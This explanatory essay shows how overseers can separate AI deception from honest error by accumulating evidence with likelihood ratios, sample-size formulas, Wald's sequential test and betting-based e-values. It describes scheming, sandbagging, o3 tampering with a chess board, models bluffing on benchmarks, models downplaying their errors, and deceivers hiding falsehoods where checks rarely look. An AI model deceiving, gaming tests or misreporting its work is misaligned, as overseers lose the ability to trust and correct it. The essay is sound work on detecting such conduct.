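# Telling deception from honest error by accumulating evidence over many interactions

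## Why a single error says little about deception

Deception detection, in AI safety, tries to establish whether an AI model is misleading the people who oversee it. Some researchers look for deception inside the model, in its internal activations or its written-out reasoning. Others can use only the false statements, contradictions and odd actions that people notice while working with the model. But honest models also make mistakes, and a mistake can look just like a lie. A single false statement is therefore weak evidence of deception, though a long run of them can be strong evidence. Statisticians have methods for combining this evidence and for working out how much of it an overseer needs.

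Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes part of a training transcript in which the model was asked to find the area of a triangle. The model kept writing 48 even though its algebra repeatedly gave 24. It corrected itself, wrote 48 again, and at one point blamed demonic possession. In its last two lines, it derived 24 and then gave the area as 48.

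An observer who saw only those last two lines would have some reason for suspicion, because the model had the right answer and gave a wrong one, as a model hiding its abilities would. But the answer key for that problem was wrong, so during training the model had earned more reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic's researchers traced the 48 to an internal feature that was already active during the problem statement, and concluded that the model had memorised the wrong answer. They could do this because they had the training data and access to the model's internals. Most observers have neither, so they must judge from the model's words alone.

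A *recorded error* is a false or inconsistent statement or action that an observer notices, such as the 48, whatever its cause. It is an *honest mistake* if limited knowledge, skill or attention caused it, and a *slip* if the agent's deception caused it. A *deceiver* is an agent that hides its real aims from its overseers. It also makes honest mistakes, because hiding its aims does not improve its knowledge, skill or attention.

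Much of the worry about deceptive AI is about scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals (goals that diverge from what humans want). A scheming model might behave helpfully while its developers test it and quite differently once they release it.

A model can contradict itself, or state something it has the means to know is false, without deceiving anybody. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. This excludes both ordinary errors and known falsehoods stated without intent to deceive. In one experiment, they gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation)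 stating that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very difficult to talk it out of the claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They think the plain statement changed what the model took to be true about itself. If that is right, Gemini contradicts itself across conversations while being honest in each.

### Why honest models state falsehoods with confidence

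In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described an honest model as one whose text is "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". When language models don't know something, they tend to guess. The result is usually called a hallucination, a plausible falsehood stated as confidently as a fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, trace the habit to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They argue that a model that fits the text well will still produce errors after this stage, even if the text contains none. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and the job of sorting one from the other. Any language model can do this job: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a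 certain probability. A model that seldom generated errors would be a good sorter. So where good sorting is impossible, a model of this kind cannot generate reliably either. The bound they derive is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies that ordinary pretraining keeps small. Birthdays make the point well. For every right date there are 364 wrong ones, so the |V|/|E| term almost vanishes. A birthday missing from the training text follows no pattern that would let anyone infer it, so the sorter does little better than a coin toss, and the bound climbs towards 1. If the model names a date at all, it will nearly always name a wrong one. Facts that turn up only once in the training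 text cause similar trouble: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training removes only some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the rest to how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right can expect 0.1 points from a guess and zero from abstaining, so guessing always scores better on average. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that bluff.

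When a model guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know, the record of its answers can look very bad. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Anyone comparing those answers would record a contradiction, even though the model had made an honest mistake.

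The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly does not count fabrications that come from gaps in a model's information as deception. But it also allows for strategic fabrication, where a false output shapes the listener's beliefs to the model's advantage. The two kinds of output could match word for word, so an observer who sees only one output can only estimate how likely each explanation is.

### What one error is worth

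The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if the agent is a deceiver divided by its probability if the agent is honest. A ratio above 1 is evidence of deception, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation is not evidence either way, even if it looks alarming.

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of opinion. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a 1% probability is odds of 1 to 99:

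odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Now take two agents of equal ability. The honest one produces a recorded error in 2% of its interactions, which is the *honest error rate*. The deceiver produces one in 3%, because it makes the same honest mistakes and also slips once in a hundred interactions. The gap of one percentage point is its *excess error rate*. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. They describe no actual model.)

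A recorded error then has a likelihood ratio of 0.03/0.02, or 3/2. If the overseer starts with a 1% probability of deception, one error raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5%. A clean interaction has a ratio of 0.97/0.98, about 0.99, and lowers the same 1% to 0.99%. Each clean interaction is weak evidence of honesty, but there are many of them, and forty in a row are enough to cancel one error.

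Suppose 10,000 agents have one interaction each, and 100 of them are deceivers. The 9,900 honest agents produce 198 recorded errors, and the deceivers produce three. Two of those three are honest mistakes, and the other is a slip in the deception. An overseer who investigated all 201 errors would find only three deceivers.

This is why the ratio is so weak. The deceiver's slips arrive mixed in with a larger number of honest mistakes, the same mistakes that an honest agent makes. If *h* is the honest error rate and *s* is the excess, the likelihood ratio of an error is (*h* + *s*)/*h*, or 1 + *s*/*h*. What counts is how large the excess is compared with the honest error rate. With the excess fixed at 1%, the effect of one error on a 1% suspicion looks like this:

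| Honest error rate | Deceiver's error rate | Likelihood ratio of an error | Suspicion after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | infinite | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 3 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 6% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.1 | 1.1% |

The top row of the table is the agent that never errs honestly. A single error from such an agent would prove deception, and people who treat one caught falsehood as proof of lying are reasoning as if they were dealing with one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. A model that always declined when unsure would move up the table, but to reach the top row it would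 also have to be unsure whenever it should be. If it still made one honest mistake per thousand interactions, an error would leave the suspicion of deception at only 10%.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the same complaint about published research on scheming. "Perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", they write, since randomness and quirks of the input produce lapses without ill intent. One example is a study of models playing chess against a strong chess program. The model o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its games, which they accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. It might also just be playing badly. Without an estimate of how often an honest player makes such moves, the likelihood ratio has no denominator, so nobody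 can say how strongly the moves indicate deception.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives an example with much stronger evidence than a 3/2 ratio. An AI system scans the daily news for an event that happens on about one day in a thousand, and it gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time. An alarm is therefore 99 times as likely on a day when the event happens as on an ordinary day. Yet about ten out of eleven alarms are false, because ordinary days outnumber event days by 999 to 1. An error with a ratio of only 3/2 does far less to raise a low starting probability. If the probability of deception starts at 1%, it would take twelve errors in a row to raise it above one half.

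The 1% prior is a judgement, and reasonable people will differ over it. A doctor can start from the share of patients who turn out to have a disease, but overseers of AI models have no such tally. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Someone who starts at 50% will be at 60% after one error, while someone who starts at 1% will be at 1.5%. If they accept the same two error rates, they will still agree that the error multiplied the odds by 3/2, which is a good reason to argue about priors and likelihood ratios separately.

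### Errors that nobody notices

This arithmetic uses recorded errors, and an observer records only the errors it notices. The share it notices can vary widely. *VISTA* (2025) reports a test in which several language models checked conversations where one turn contradicts an earlier one. When the checkers also received the earlier dialogue, their F1 scores on the same conversations rose by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and 61.2 for GPT-5. F1 combines the share of contradictions that a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

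The 2% and 3% error rates in the running example therefore depend on how the observer checks. If the observer noticed only half of all errors, the rates would fall to 1% and 1.5%. The ratio for an error would still be 3/2, but errors would be recorded half as often, so the evidence would build up about half as fast. But a deceiver has a motive to put its falsehoods where people rarely look, so the observer might catch half of the honest mistakes and only a tenth of the falsehoods. The rates would then be 1% and 1.1%, and an error would be almost no evidence of deception. Checks aimed where a deceiver has most to gain could have the opposite effect. If they caught every falsehood and half of the honest mistakes, the rates would be 1% and 2%, and the ratio would rise to 2.

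Checkers also raise false alarms. If a checker wrongly flags a further 1% of interactions regardless of the agent, the rates become 3% and 4% and the ratio drops to 4/3. A change in the checking can also make an honest agent look suspicious. If close inspection finds a 2% error rate, the agent looks bad next to a 1% baseline from more casual inspection, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

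## How many interactions it takes to separate two error rates

An overseer who has seen one error will usually see more of the agent's work. Each new interaction has its own likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies the odds from the previous interaction by this ratio, so the final odds are the starting odds times the product of all the ratios.

The deceiver in the running example averages three errors in 100 interactions. For an agent with that record, the three errors contribute a factor of (3/2)³, or about 3.4, and the 97 clean interactions contribute (0.97/0.98)⁹⁷, or about 0.37. The product is about 1.25, which raises a 1% suspicion to about 1.25%. The hundred interactions together are weaker evidence than a single error, because the clean ones cancel most of what the errors contribute.

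Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the interactions are independent for both an honest agent and a deceiver. For either kind of agent, an error today must not change the chance of an error tomorrow. If errors come in clusters, this condition fails and the product overstates the evidence.

### Adding weights of evidence

Long products are awkward to work with, so statisticians take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the *weight of evidence*, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the running example, an error adds 0.405 nats to the case for deception, and a clean interaction subtracts 0.0103 nats.

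*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the use of the likelihood ratio as a measure of evidence back to Johann Lambert in 1760. Alan Turing used it daily to break codes in the Second World War. His wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), which stayed secret for decades, explains the method with the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed (a likelihood ratio of 8/3), his father died of heart failure (12/5), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Turing admits that the statistics behind these ratios are "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". Multiplying the three ratios gives 64, which raises the odds to 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

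Turing did this calculation by addition, in a unit he called the deciban. One deciban multiplies the odds by the tenth root of 10, or about 1.26. I. J. Good, his main statistical assistant in 1941, notes in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already used the logarithm in 1878 and called it the weight of evidence, which Turing did not know. Good also thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that a person could feel. In the running example, an error is worth 1.8 decibans, which an overseer would feel, while a clean interaction is worth about −0.04, which is too small to feel. This may partly explain why people remember an agent's errors and forget the long clean stretches between them.

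The total weight is also the best summary of the record that an overseer could have. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if two hypotheses each give definite probabilities to the data, no test does better than condemning the agent when the likelihood ratio passes a limit. Any other test with the same false-alarm rate (the probability of condemning an honest agent) has a miss rate (the probability of clearing a deceiver) at least as high. When each interaction is recorded only as an error or not, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of interactions and the number of errors. So the overseer can simply count errors, and reducing the number of interactions needed would require a richer record rather than a cleverer analysis of the same one.

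### What an average interaction is worth

Over 1,000 interactions, the deceiver makes 30 recorded errors on average, which add 12.2 nats of evidence for deception. Its 970 clean interactions subtract 9.9, leaving about 2.2 nats, or 0.0022 per interaction. An honest agent makes 20 errors on average, which add 8.1 nats, and its 980 clean interactions subtract 10.1. The net evidence for this agent favors honesty by about 0.0019 nats per interaction.

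The 0.0022 is the *relative entropy* of the two error rates, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. It is the average weight of evidence that one interaction supplies when the agent is a deceiver. If *h* is the honest error rate and *d* is the deceiver's, it is

D = *d* ln(*d*/*h*) + (1 − *d*) ln((1 − *d*)/(1 − *h*))

Good recounts that Turing calculated the same kind of average to judge in advance whether a codebreaking procedure called Banburismus would be worth the trouble. An overseer can use D to judge the same thing about checking interactions before starting. In the running example, D is just under 0.01 decibans, so it would take about a hundred interactions with a deceiver to supply the one deciban of evidence that Good thought a person could feel.

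A simpler formula makes it easier to see what D depends on. Write the deceiver's rate as *h* + *s*, where *s* is the excess. For small *x*, ln(1 + *x*) is close to *x* − *x*²/2. Putting this into the two halves of D, and dropping terms in *s*³ and beyond, gives

errors: (*h* + *s*) ln(1 + *s*/*h*) ≈ *s* + *s*²/(2*h*)

clean interactions: (1 − *h* − *s*) ln(1 − *s*/(1 − *h*)) ≈ −*s* + *s*²/(2(1 − *h*))

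The two *s* terms cancel, and what remains is

D ≈ *s*² / (2*h*(1 − *h*))

The excess appears squared because a smaller excess both reduces the number of surplus errors the deceiver makes and weakens the evidence from each error, whose likelihood ratio is 1 + *s*/*h*. Halving the excess therefore cuts the evidence per interaction to about a quarter, so the overseer needs about four times as many interactions.

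The approximation is accurate when the excess is small compared with the honest error rate. In the running example, the excess is half the honest rate, and the formula gives 0.0026, while the exact value is 0.0022. With an excess of 0.1 percentage points, the formula's result is within 2% of the exact value.

### A test of fixed length

Suppose the overseer decides in advance to check *n* interactions, count the errors, and judge the agent deceptive if the count reaches a set limit. (Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough usually takes fewer interactions.) How large must *n* be for both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate to be 1%?

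Over *n* interactions, an honest agent with error rate *h* makes *nh* errors on average, but the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(*nh*(1 − *h*)). After 100 interactions, the honest agent has made 2 errors, give or take 1.4, and the deceiver 3, give or take 1.7. These ranges overlap too much to tell the two agents apart. After 5,200 interactions, the figures are 104, give or take 10, and 156, give or take 12. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to *n*, while the chance variation grows only in proportion to √*n*, so the ranges eventually stop overlapping.

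For a bell-shaped distribution, about 1% of results lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and about 1% lie that far below it. The limit must therefore sit 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average and 2.33 below the deceiver's:

*nh* + 2.33√(*nh*(1 − *h*)) = *nd* − 2.33√(*nd*(1 − *d*))

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.33² × (√(*h*(1 − *h*)) + √(*d*(1 − *d*)))² / *s*²

For rates of 2% and 3%, this takes about 5,200 interactions, with a limit of 128 errors. Factories face the same problem when they test whether a process produces too many defective parts. *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, also finds the sample size by using a bell curve in place of the exact distribution of the count.

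The table applies the formula to other error rates. All the numbers are rounded and apply when interactions are independent and the overseer already knows the error rates.

| Honest error rate | Excess of 1 point | Excess of 0.5 points | Excess of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 460 | 920 | 4,600 |
| 0.2% | 1,300 | 3,500 | 53,000 |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 6,300 | 118,000 |
| 1% | 3,100 | 10,600 | 225,000 |
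| 2% | 5,200 | 19,000 | 435,000 |
| 5% | 11,000 | 43,000 | 1,040,000 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1,960,000 |

The top row needs a different calculation because, with an honest error rate of zero, any error proves deception and the overseer only has to wait for one. If the agent makes one error per hundred interactions, the chance of seeing none in *n* interactions is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about 460 interactions. Halving the excess error rate only doubles this number, because a single error is still proof. The square law starts to apply once honest errors are common enough to make deceptive ones hard to tell apart. At an honest rate of 2%, an excess ten times smaller takes 83 times as many interactions.

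Even a 0.2% rate of honest error raises the number of interactions needed from 460 to 1,300, and a 10% rate raises it to 20,000. Making models more accurate, or more willing to admit that they don't know, therefore also makes deception easier to detect, provided the deceiver still slips as often as before.

Reducing the false-alarm and miss rates tenfold takes less than twice as much checking. If the overseer wanted rates of 0.1% instead of 1%, the 2.33 in the formula would become 3.09, and the number of interactions needed would rise from 5,200 to about 9,200.

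### How much the starting probability matters

The starting odds matter for a long test just as they do for a single error. If one agent in a hundred is a deceiver, about half of the agents that the 5,200-interaction test flags are honest.

The overseer can do better by looking at the actual count. An agent with 128 errors has just reached the limit, and the likelihood ratio of its record is about 0.9. That is no evidence of deception, so a 1% prior probability of deception stays at about 1%. With 140 errors, the ratio is about 130, which raises the same prior to 57%. It takes 151 errors to raise it above 99%.

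So if the aim is to reach a given level of confidence, the starting probability has to come in. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. From a starting probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the evidence must multiply the odds by 297, which is 5.7 nats. A deceiver supplies 0.0022 nats per interaction, so on average it takes about 2,600 interactions. The same division gives the other rows:

| Starting probability of deception | Weight needed for 99% (nats) | Average number of interactions |
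|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 | 2,100 |
| 25% | 5.7 | 2,600 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 4,100 |
| 0.5% | 9.9 | 4,500 |
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 5,200 |
| One in a million | 18.4 | 8,300 |

(The 5,200 for a starting probability of 0.1% matches the length of the fixed test only by coincidence.)

Someone who starts at 25% thinks deception is 250 times as likely as someone who starts at 0.1% does, but needs half as many interactions to be convinced, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. The number is also inversely proportional to the square of the deceiver's excess error rate, so halving the excess quadruples it. The person who started at 25% would then need about 9,600 interactions, more than someone who started at one in a million needs with the original excess.

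These are averages, and individual records vary a great deal. Turing found that if the weight of evidence follows a bell curve, its variance in nats is twice its mean, and Good calls the variance "disconcertingly large" for both radar and Banburismus. The running example has much the same spread. After 2,600 interactions, about one deceiver in six would have a record too weak to raise a 25% suspicion above 74%.

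Published estimates that could serve as a starting probability concern scheming, and they differ in which systems they cover. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the probability at about 25% that a model performs well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. This estimate assumes that the model has coherent goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans, and that its developers trained it by standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. He reasons that a very wide range of goals would give a model this motive. But the extra strategic reasoning might hurt the model's performance in training, so training might select against scheming.

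The 25% is therefore not an estimate for any model people could use in 2023. It also covers only schemers, a narrower group than "deceivers" here. Carlsmith separates schemers from the wider class of AIs that pretend to be more aligned than they are, and he expects advanced AIs trained on careless human feedback to do some of this pretending by default. An overseer who worries about any hidden aim might reasonably start with a probability above 25%.

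Later estimates also depend heavily on the system. Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, again gave a probability of about 25%, for the first AIs capable of making top human experts obsolete. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) gives a much lower probability, perhaps 0.5%, that the best systems inside AI companies at the time were scheming in a moderately coherent way, assuming no substantial new evidence of scheming had appeared. It puts the probability several times higher by the end of the year. Lowering the probability from 25% to 0.5% raises the average number of interactions from 2,600 to 4,500. This increase is substantial, but its effect is small compared with that of a wrong guess about how often a deceiver slips.

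A few strong observations can overcome a tiny starting probability. Turing imagines three intercepted messages with the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places. He guesses the odds that the cipher has such a rule at one in five million. But a given pair of letters appears in a given place by chance only once in 676 messages, so each message provides 6.5 nats of evidence for the rule, as much as sixteen errors in the running example. Three messages bring the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. Turing calls the argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allows only two explanations, a permanent rule or pure chance, when there might be a rule for that day only. The overseer's calculation has the same weakness, because it compares only a deceiver at 3% with an honest agent at 2%, when the agent might be honest but a little worse at its job.

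### Pooling the records of many copies

A person who uses a model ten times a day would need about 17 months to collect 5,200 interactions. But a popular model runs as many copies, all with the same weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds). If the copies also share aims and a tendency to make mistakes, an error in one user's conversation is evidence about every copy. One interaction from each of 5,200 users then provides as much evidence as 5,200 interactions from one user. A large service could collect that many within minutes.

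An interaction counts as evidence only once it has been checked, however, so the overseer is limited by how many it can check. If it takes ten minutes to establish whether an interaction contains an error, 5,200 interactions take about 870 hours, or five months of one person's full-time work. The 435,000 interactions needed to detect an excess of 0.1 points would take one person more than 35 years. Automated checkers can reduce this work, but they miss some errors and flag others that aren't there. The overseer also can't rely on the models to report their own errors. Redwood Research says current systems tend to downplay their errors and make failures less visible where they can, and it suspects they are often unaware of doing so.

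Someone also has to combine the records. If a thousand users each notice one error and never compare notes, each has a likelihood ratio of only 3/2. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) uses open-source intelligence (publicly available information) to look for scheming incidents in real use, because models may behave in evaluations in ways that never occur in ordinary use. Public reports can reveal serious cases that no single user would connect, but they cannot easily give an error rate, because people publish the strange conversations and not the far more numerous dull ones. For the calculations in this section, the overseer needs a random sample of all interactions.

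The choice of what counts as one interaction matters little, as long as the honest and deceptive error rates use the same unit. Suppose the 2% and 3% apply to single answers, and the overseer instead records whether each ten-answer conversation contains any error. If the answers are independent, the rates become about 18% and 26%, and the fixed test takes about 580 conversations, or 5,800 answers instead of 5,200. The small increase comes from treating a conversation with three errors the same as a conversation with one.

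Whether the copies are alike matters much more. A new version of a model may have different aims and a different honest error rate, so its developer cannot simply add its record to the old version's. Copies of the same version can also differ, depending on what they are doing. Redwood Research estimates a perhaps 8% chance that some instances of the best systems of April 2026 seriously pursue a strongly misaligned objective, and a 0.5% chance that the systems themselves are scheming. It expects most of the 8% risk to come from very large, long-running arrangements of AI agents.

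If only one copy in ten is a deceiver, the pooled error rate is 2.1% instead of 3%. The excess shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.1, so the fixed test needs 435,000 checked interactions instead of 5,200. An overseer who suspects deception in a particular kind of use, such as long autonomous tasks, should therefore pool those records separately. If every copy doing that work is a deceiver, 5,200 interactions are enough again.

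## Testing after every interaction instead of fixing the number in advance

An overseer who runs the fixed test has to check all 5,200 interactions, even if the agent's record looks terrible after 1,000. Testing the record every week and stopping at the first significant result has a much higher false-alarm rate than the fixed test.

Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce a calculation from 1969 that gives the size of the problem. A researcher collects data in equal batches. After each batch, the researcher runs an ordinary 5% test on everything collected so far, and stops at the first significant result. If there is no effect to find, the chance of a false alarm is:

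| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 37.6% in a simulated study with 100 looks at the data. A researcher who never stops looking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Each test gives an honest agent another chance to be flagged because of an unlucky streak. At the 5% level, fifty tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Repeated tests on a growing record share most of their data, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises more slowly, but it keeps rising.

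An overseer can test after every interaction without distorting the odds of deception, because the likelihood ratio of a record does not depend on why the overseer stopped collecting it. Three errors in 100 interactions are the same evidence whether the overseer planned to stop at 100 or stopped there on a whim. But an overseer who also wants a false-alarm rate of 1% needs thresholds that account for the repeated testing.

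### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the standard solution, the sequential probability ratio test. In the running example, it works like this:

1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. After each interaction, add 0.405 if it contained a recorded error and subtract 0.0103 if it was clean.
3. If the sum reaches +4.6, stop and judge the agent a deceiver. If it reaches −4.6, stop and clear the agent. Otherwise, check another interaction.

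The sum is just the total weight of evidence so far, in nats. Suppose an agent makes errors at interactions 30, 55 and 70:

| Interactions | What happens | Running sum at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | 29 clean | −0.30 |
| 30 | error | 0.11 |
| 31–54 | 24 clean | −0.14 |
| 55 | error | 0.27 |
| 56–69 | 14 clean | 0.12 |
| 70 | error | 0.53 |
| 71–100 | 30 clean | 0.22 |

After 100 interactions, the sum is about a twentieth of the way to the upper limit. A new agent's sum starts at zero and would reach the upper limit after 12 errors in a row, or the lower limit after 449 clean interactions in a row.

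The limits come from the tolerated error rates. Consider all the possible records that end at the upper limit, and let *A* be the likelihood ratio at that limit. Each of these records is at least *A* times as probable from a deceiver as from an honest agent, because otherwise the sum would not have reached the limit. Adding up the probabilities of all these records gives

P(condemn, if deceiver) ≥ *A* × P(condemn, if honest)

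The overseer wants the probability on the left to be 99% and the one on the right to be 1%, so *A* should be 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6. By the same argument, the likelihood ratio at the lower limit should be 1/99, and its logarithm is −4.6. For other error rates, the limits are

upper limit = ln((1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate)

lower limit = ln(miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate))

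This argument does not depend on the number of checks, so the overseer can check after every interaction. The true false-alarm rate is a bit below 1%, because the last error usually carries the sum a little past the upper limit.

An overseer can use an equivalent rule that counts errors instead of adding logarithms. The overseer multiplies the number of interactions by 2.47%, a rate between the honest agent's 2% and the deceiver's 3%, then condemns the agent if it has made at least 11.05 more errors than that and clears it if it has made at least 11.05 fewer. After 1,000 interactions, the overseer condemns an agent with 36 or more errors and clears one with 13 or fewer. After 2,000, the thresholds are 61 and 38.

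### How long Wald's test takes

The average length follows from a simple fact about running sums. On average, the final sum equals the number of interactions times the average weight of each one. A deceiver ends at +4.6 in 99% of tests and at −4.6 in 1%, so its final sum averages 4.5. It supplies 0.0022 nats per interaction, so its test takes about 2,030 interactions on average. An honest agent's final sum averages −4.5, and its evidence builds up a little more slowly, at 0.0019 nats per interaction, so its test takes about 2,320. (The small overshoot at the upper limit adds about 3% to the deceiver's figure.)

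The fixed test takes 5,200 interactions, so testing after every interaction cuts the checking by more than half. The reduction is larger when the overseer is stricter. With error rates of 0.1% instead of 1%, Wald's test takes about 3,100 interactions for a deceiver and 3,500 for an honest agent, while the fixed test takes 9,200.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with false-alarm and miss rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. This holds whether the agent is honest or deceptive.

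But the length of a single test varies a great deal. About half of tests on deceivers would reach a limit within 1,700 interactions, and one in ten within about 800. Another one in ten would still be undecided after 3,800. About 3% of tests on deceivers and 5% of tests on honest agents would run past 5,200, so the fixed test would have been quicker in those cases. An overseer who could run only 2,030 checks would often run out before reaching a verdict.

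The test also takes longest when an agent's error rate falls between the two rates it was designed to tell apart. The optimality proof covers only agents with error rates of 2% or 3%. At about 2.5%, the evidence from errors and clean interactions nearly cancels, so the sum hardly drifts towards either verdict. The average length rises to about 5,100 interactions, and the verdict is little better than chance. Sanborn and Hills describe the same problem with coins. If a researcher tests whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time, and the coin is actually fair, the likelihood ratio will eventually strongly favour one of the two wrong answers. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if one of the hypotheses is true.

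### When the deceiver's error rate is unknown

To run Wald's test, the overseer has to specify exactly how a deceiver would behave, which is possible in a simple enough setting. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a likelihood-ratio test to separate sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, from honest incompetence. In its simple mathematical game, researchers can work out how an optimal sandbagger would play and how likely each sequence of rewards would be. They also need a definite policy for the honest agent, such as always choosing the worst option. An overseer of a language model has no such formula for the deceiver, so the 3% in the running example is a guess about how often it slips.

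It is easier to see how to deal with an unknown rate by thinking of the test as a bet. The overseer starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the agent's honesty. Each recorded error multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each clean interaction multiplies it by 0.97/0.98. If the agent is honest, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

so the bet is fair, and the overseer can't expect to make money from it. Statisticians use the term *e-value* for a quantity like this multiplier, which is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test (here, that the agent is honest) is true. If the agent is honest and errs less than 2% of the time, the average is below 1 and the overseer loses money. The same bet therefore works against every honest agent with an error rate of 2% or less.

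Suppose many overseers each start with a stake of 1, bet against an honest agent, and stop if the stake reaches 100. The bets are fair, so the average final stake can't be more than 1, and at most one overseer in a hundred can reach 100. This is an example of Ville's inequality: the probability that fair bets ever multiply the stake by at least *k* is at most 1/*k*, no matter how long the betting continues. An overseer who raises the alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever condemning an honest agent. Statisticians call this guarantee *anytime-valid*. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, an e-value test designed to keep false alarms below 5% gave false alarms in 2.2% of studies.

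So far this is Wald's test without the lower limit. The overseer never clears an agent, but can keep watching for as long as they like. The advantage of betting is that the overseer can split the stake, for example by putting a tenth of it on each of ten possible error rates for a deceiver. Each part then grows or shrinks by its own multipliers. Each bet is fair against an honest agent, so the total is fair too, and Ville's inequality still applies.

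Splitting the stake requires more evidence than placing it all on the true rate. If only one of the ten rates is right, the tenth of the stake on that rate has to grow by a factor of 1,000, rather than 100, for the total to reach 100. The extra factor of ten takes another 2.3 nats of evidence. The table shows the average number of interactions before an alarm, ignoring overshoot, for a stake placed entirely on 3% and for one split over ten rates that include the true one. The last column is an upper estimate because the other nine bets may also make money.

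| Deceiver's true error rate | Whole stake on 3% | Stake split over ten rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | no alarm for about 93% of deceivers | 70,000 |
| 3% | 2,080 | 3,120 |
| 5% | 440 | 420 |

If the guess of 3% is right, splitting the stake takes 50% more interactions. But if the deceiver errs only 2.2% of the time, an overseer who bet everything on 3% usually loses the stake and never detects the deception. The split bet detects it after 70,000 interactions, mostly because an excess of 0.2 percentage points is hard to detect with any test. Since no one knows much about how often a deceiver would err, splitting the stake seems well worth the extra interactions.

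The overseer doesn't have to list the rates by hand, either. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, spread their stake evenly over a continuous range of bet sizes. They prove that the average detection time then grows as 1/η², apart from a logarithmic factor, where η is the size of the deviation. The fixed test also scales as 1/η², and the logarithmic factor reflects the slightly longer time needed because the tester doesn't know η.

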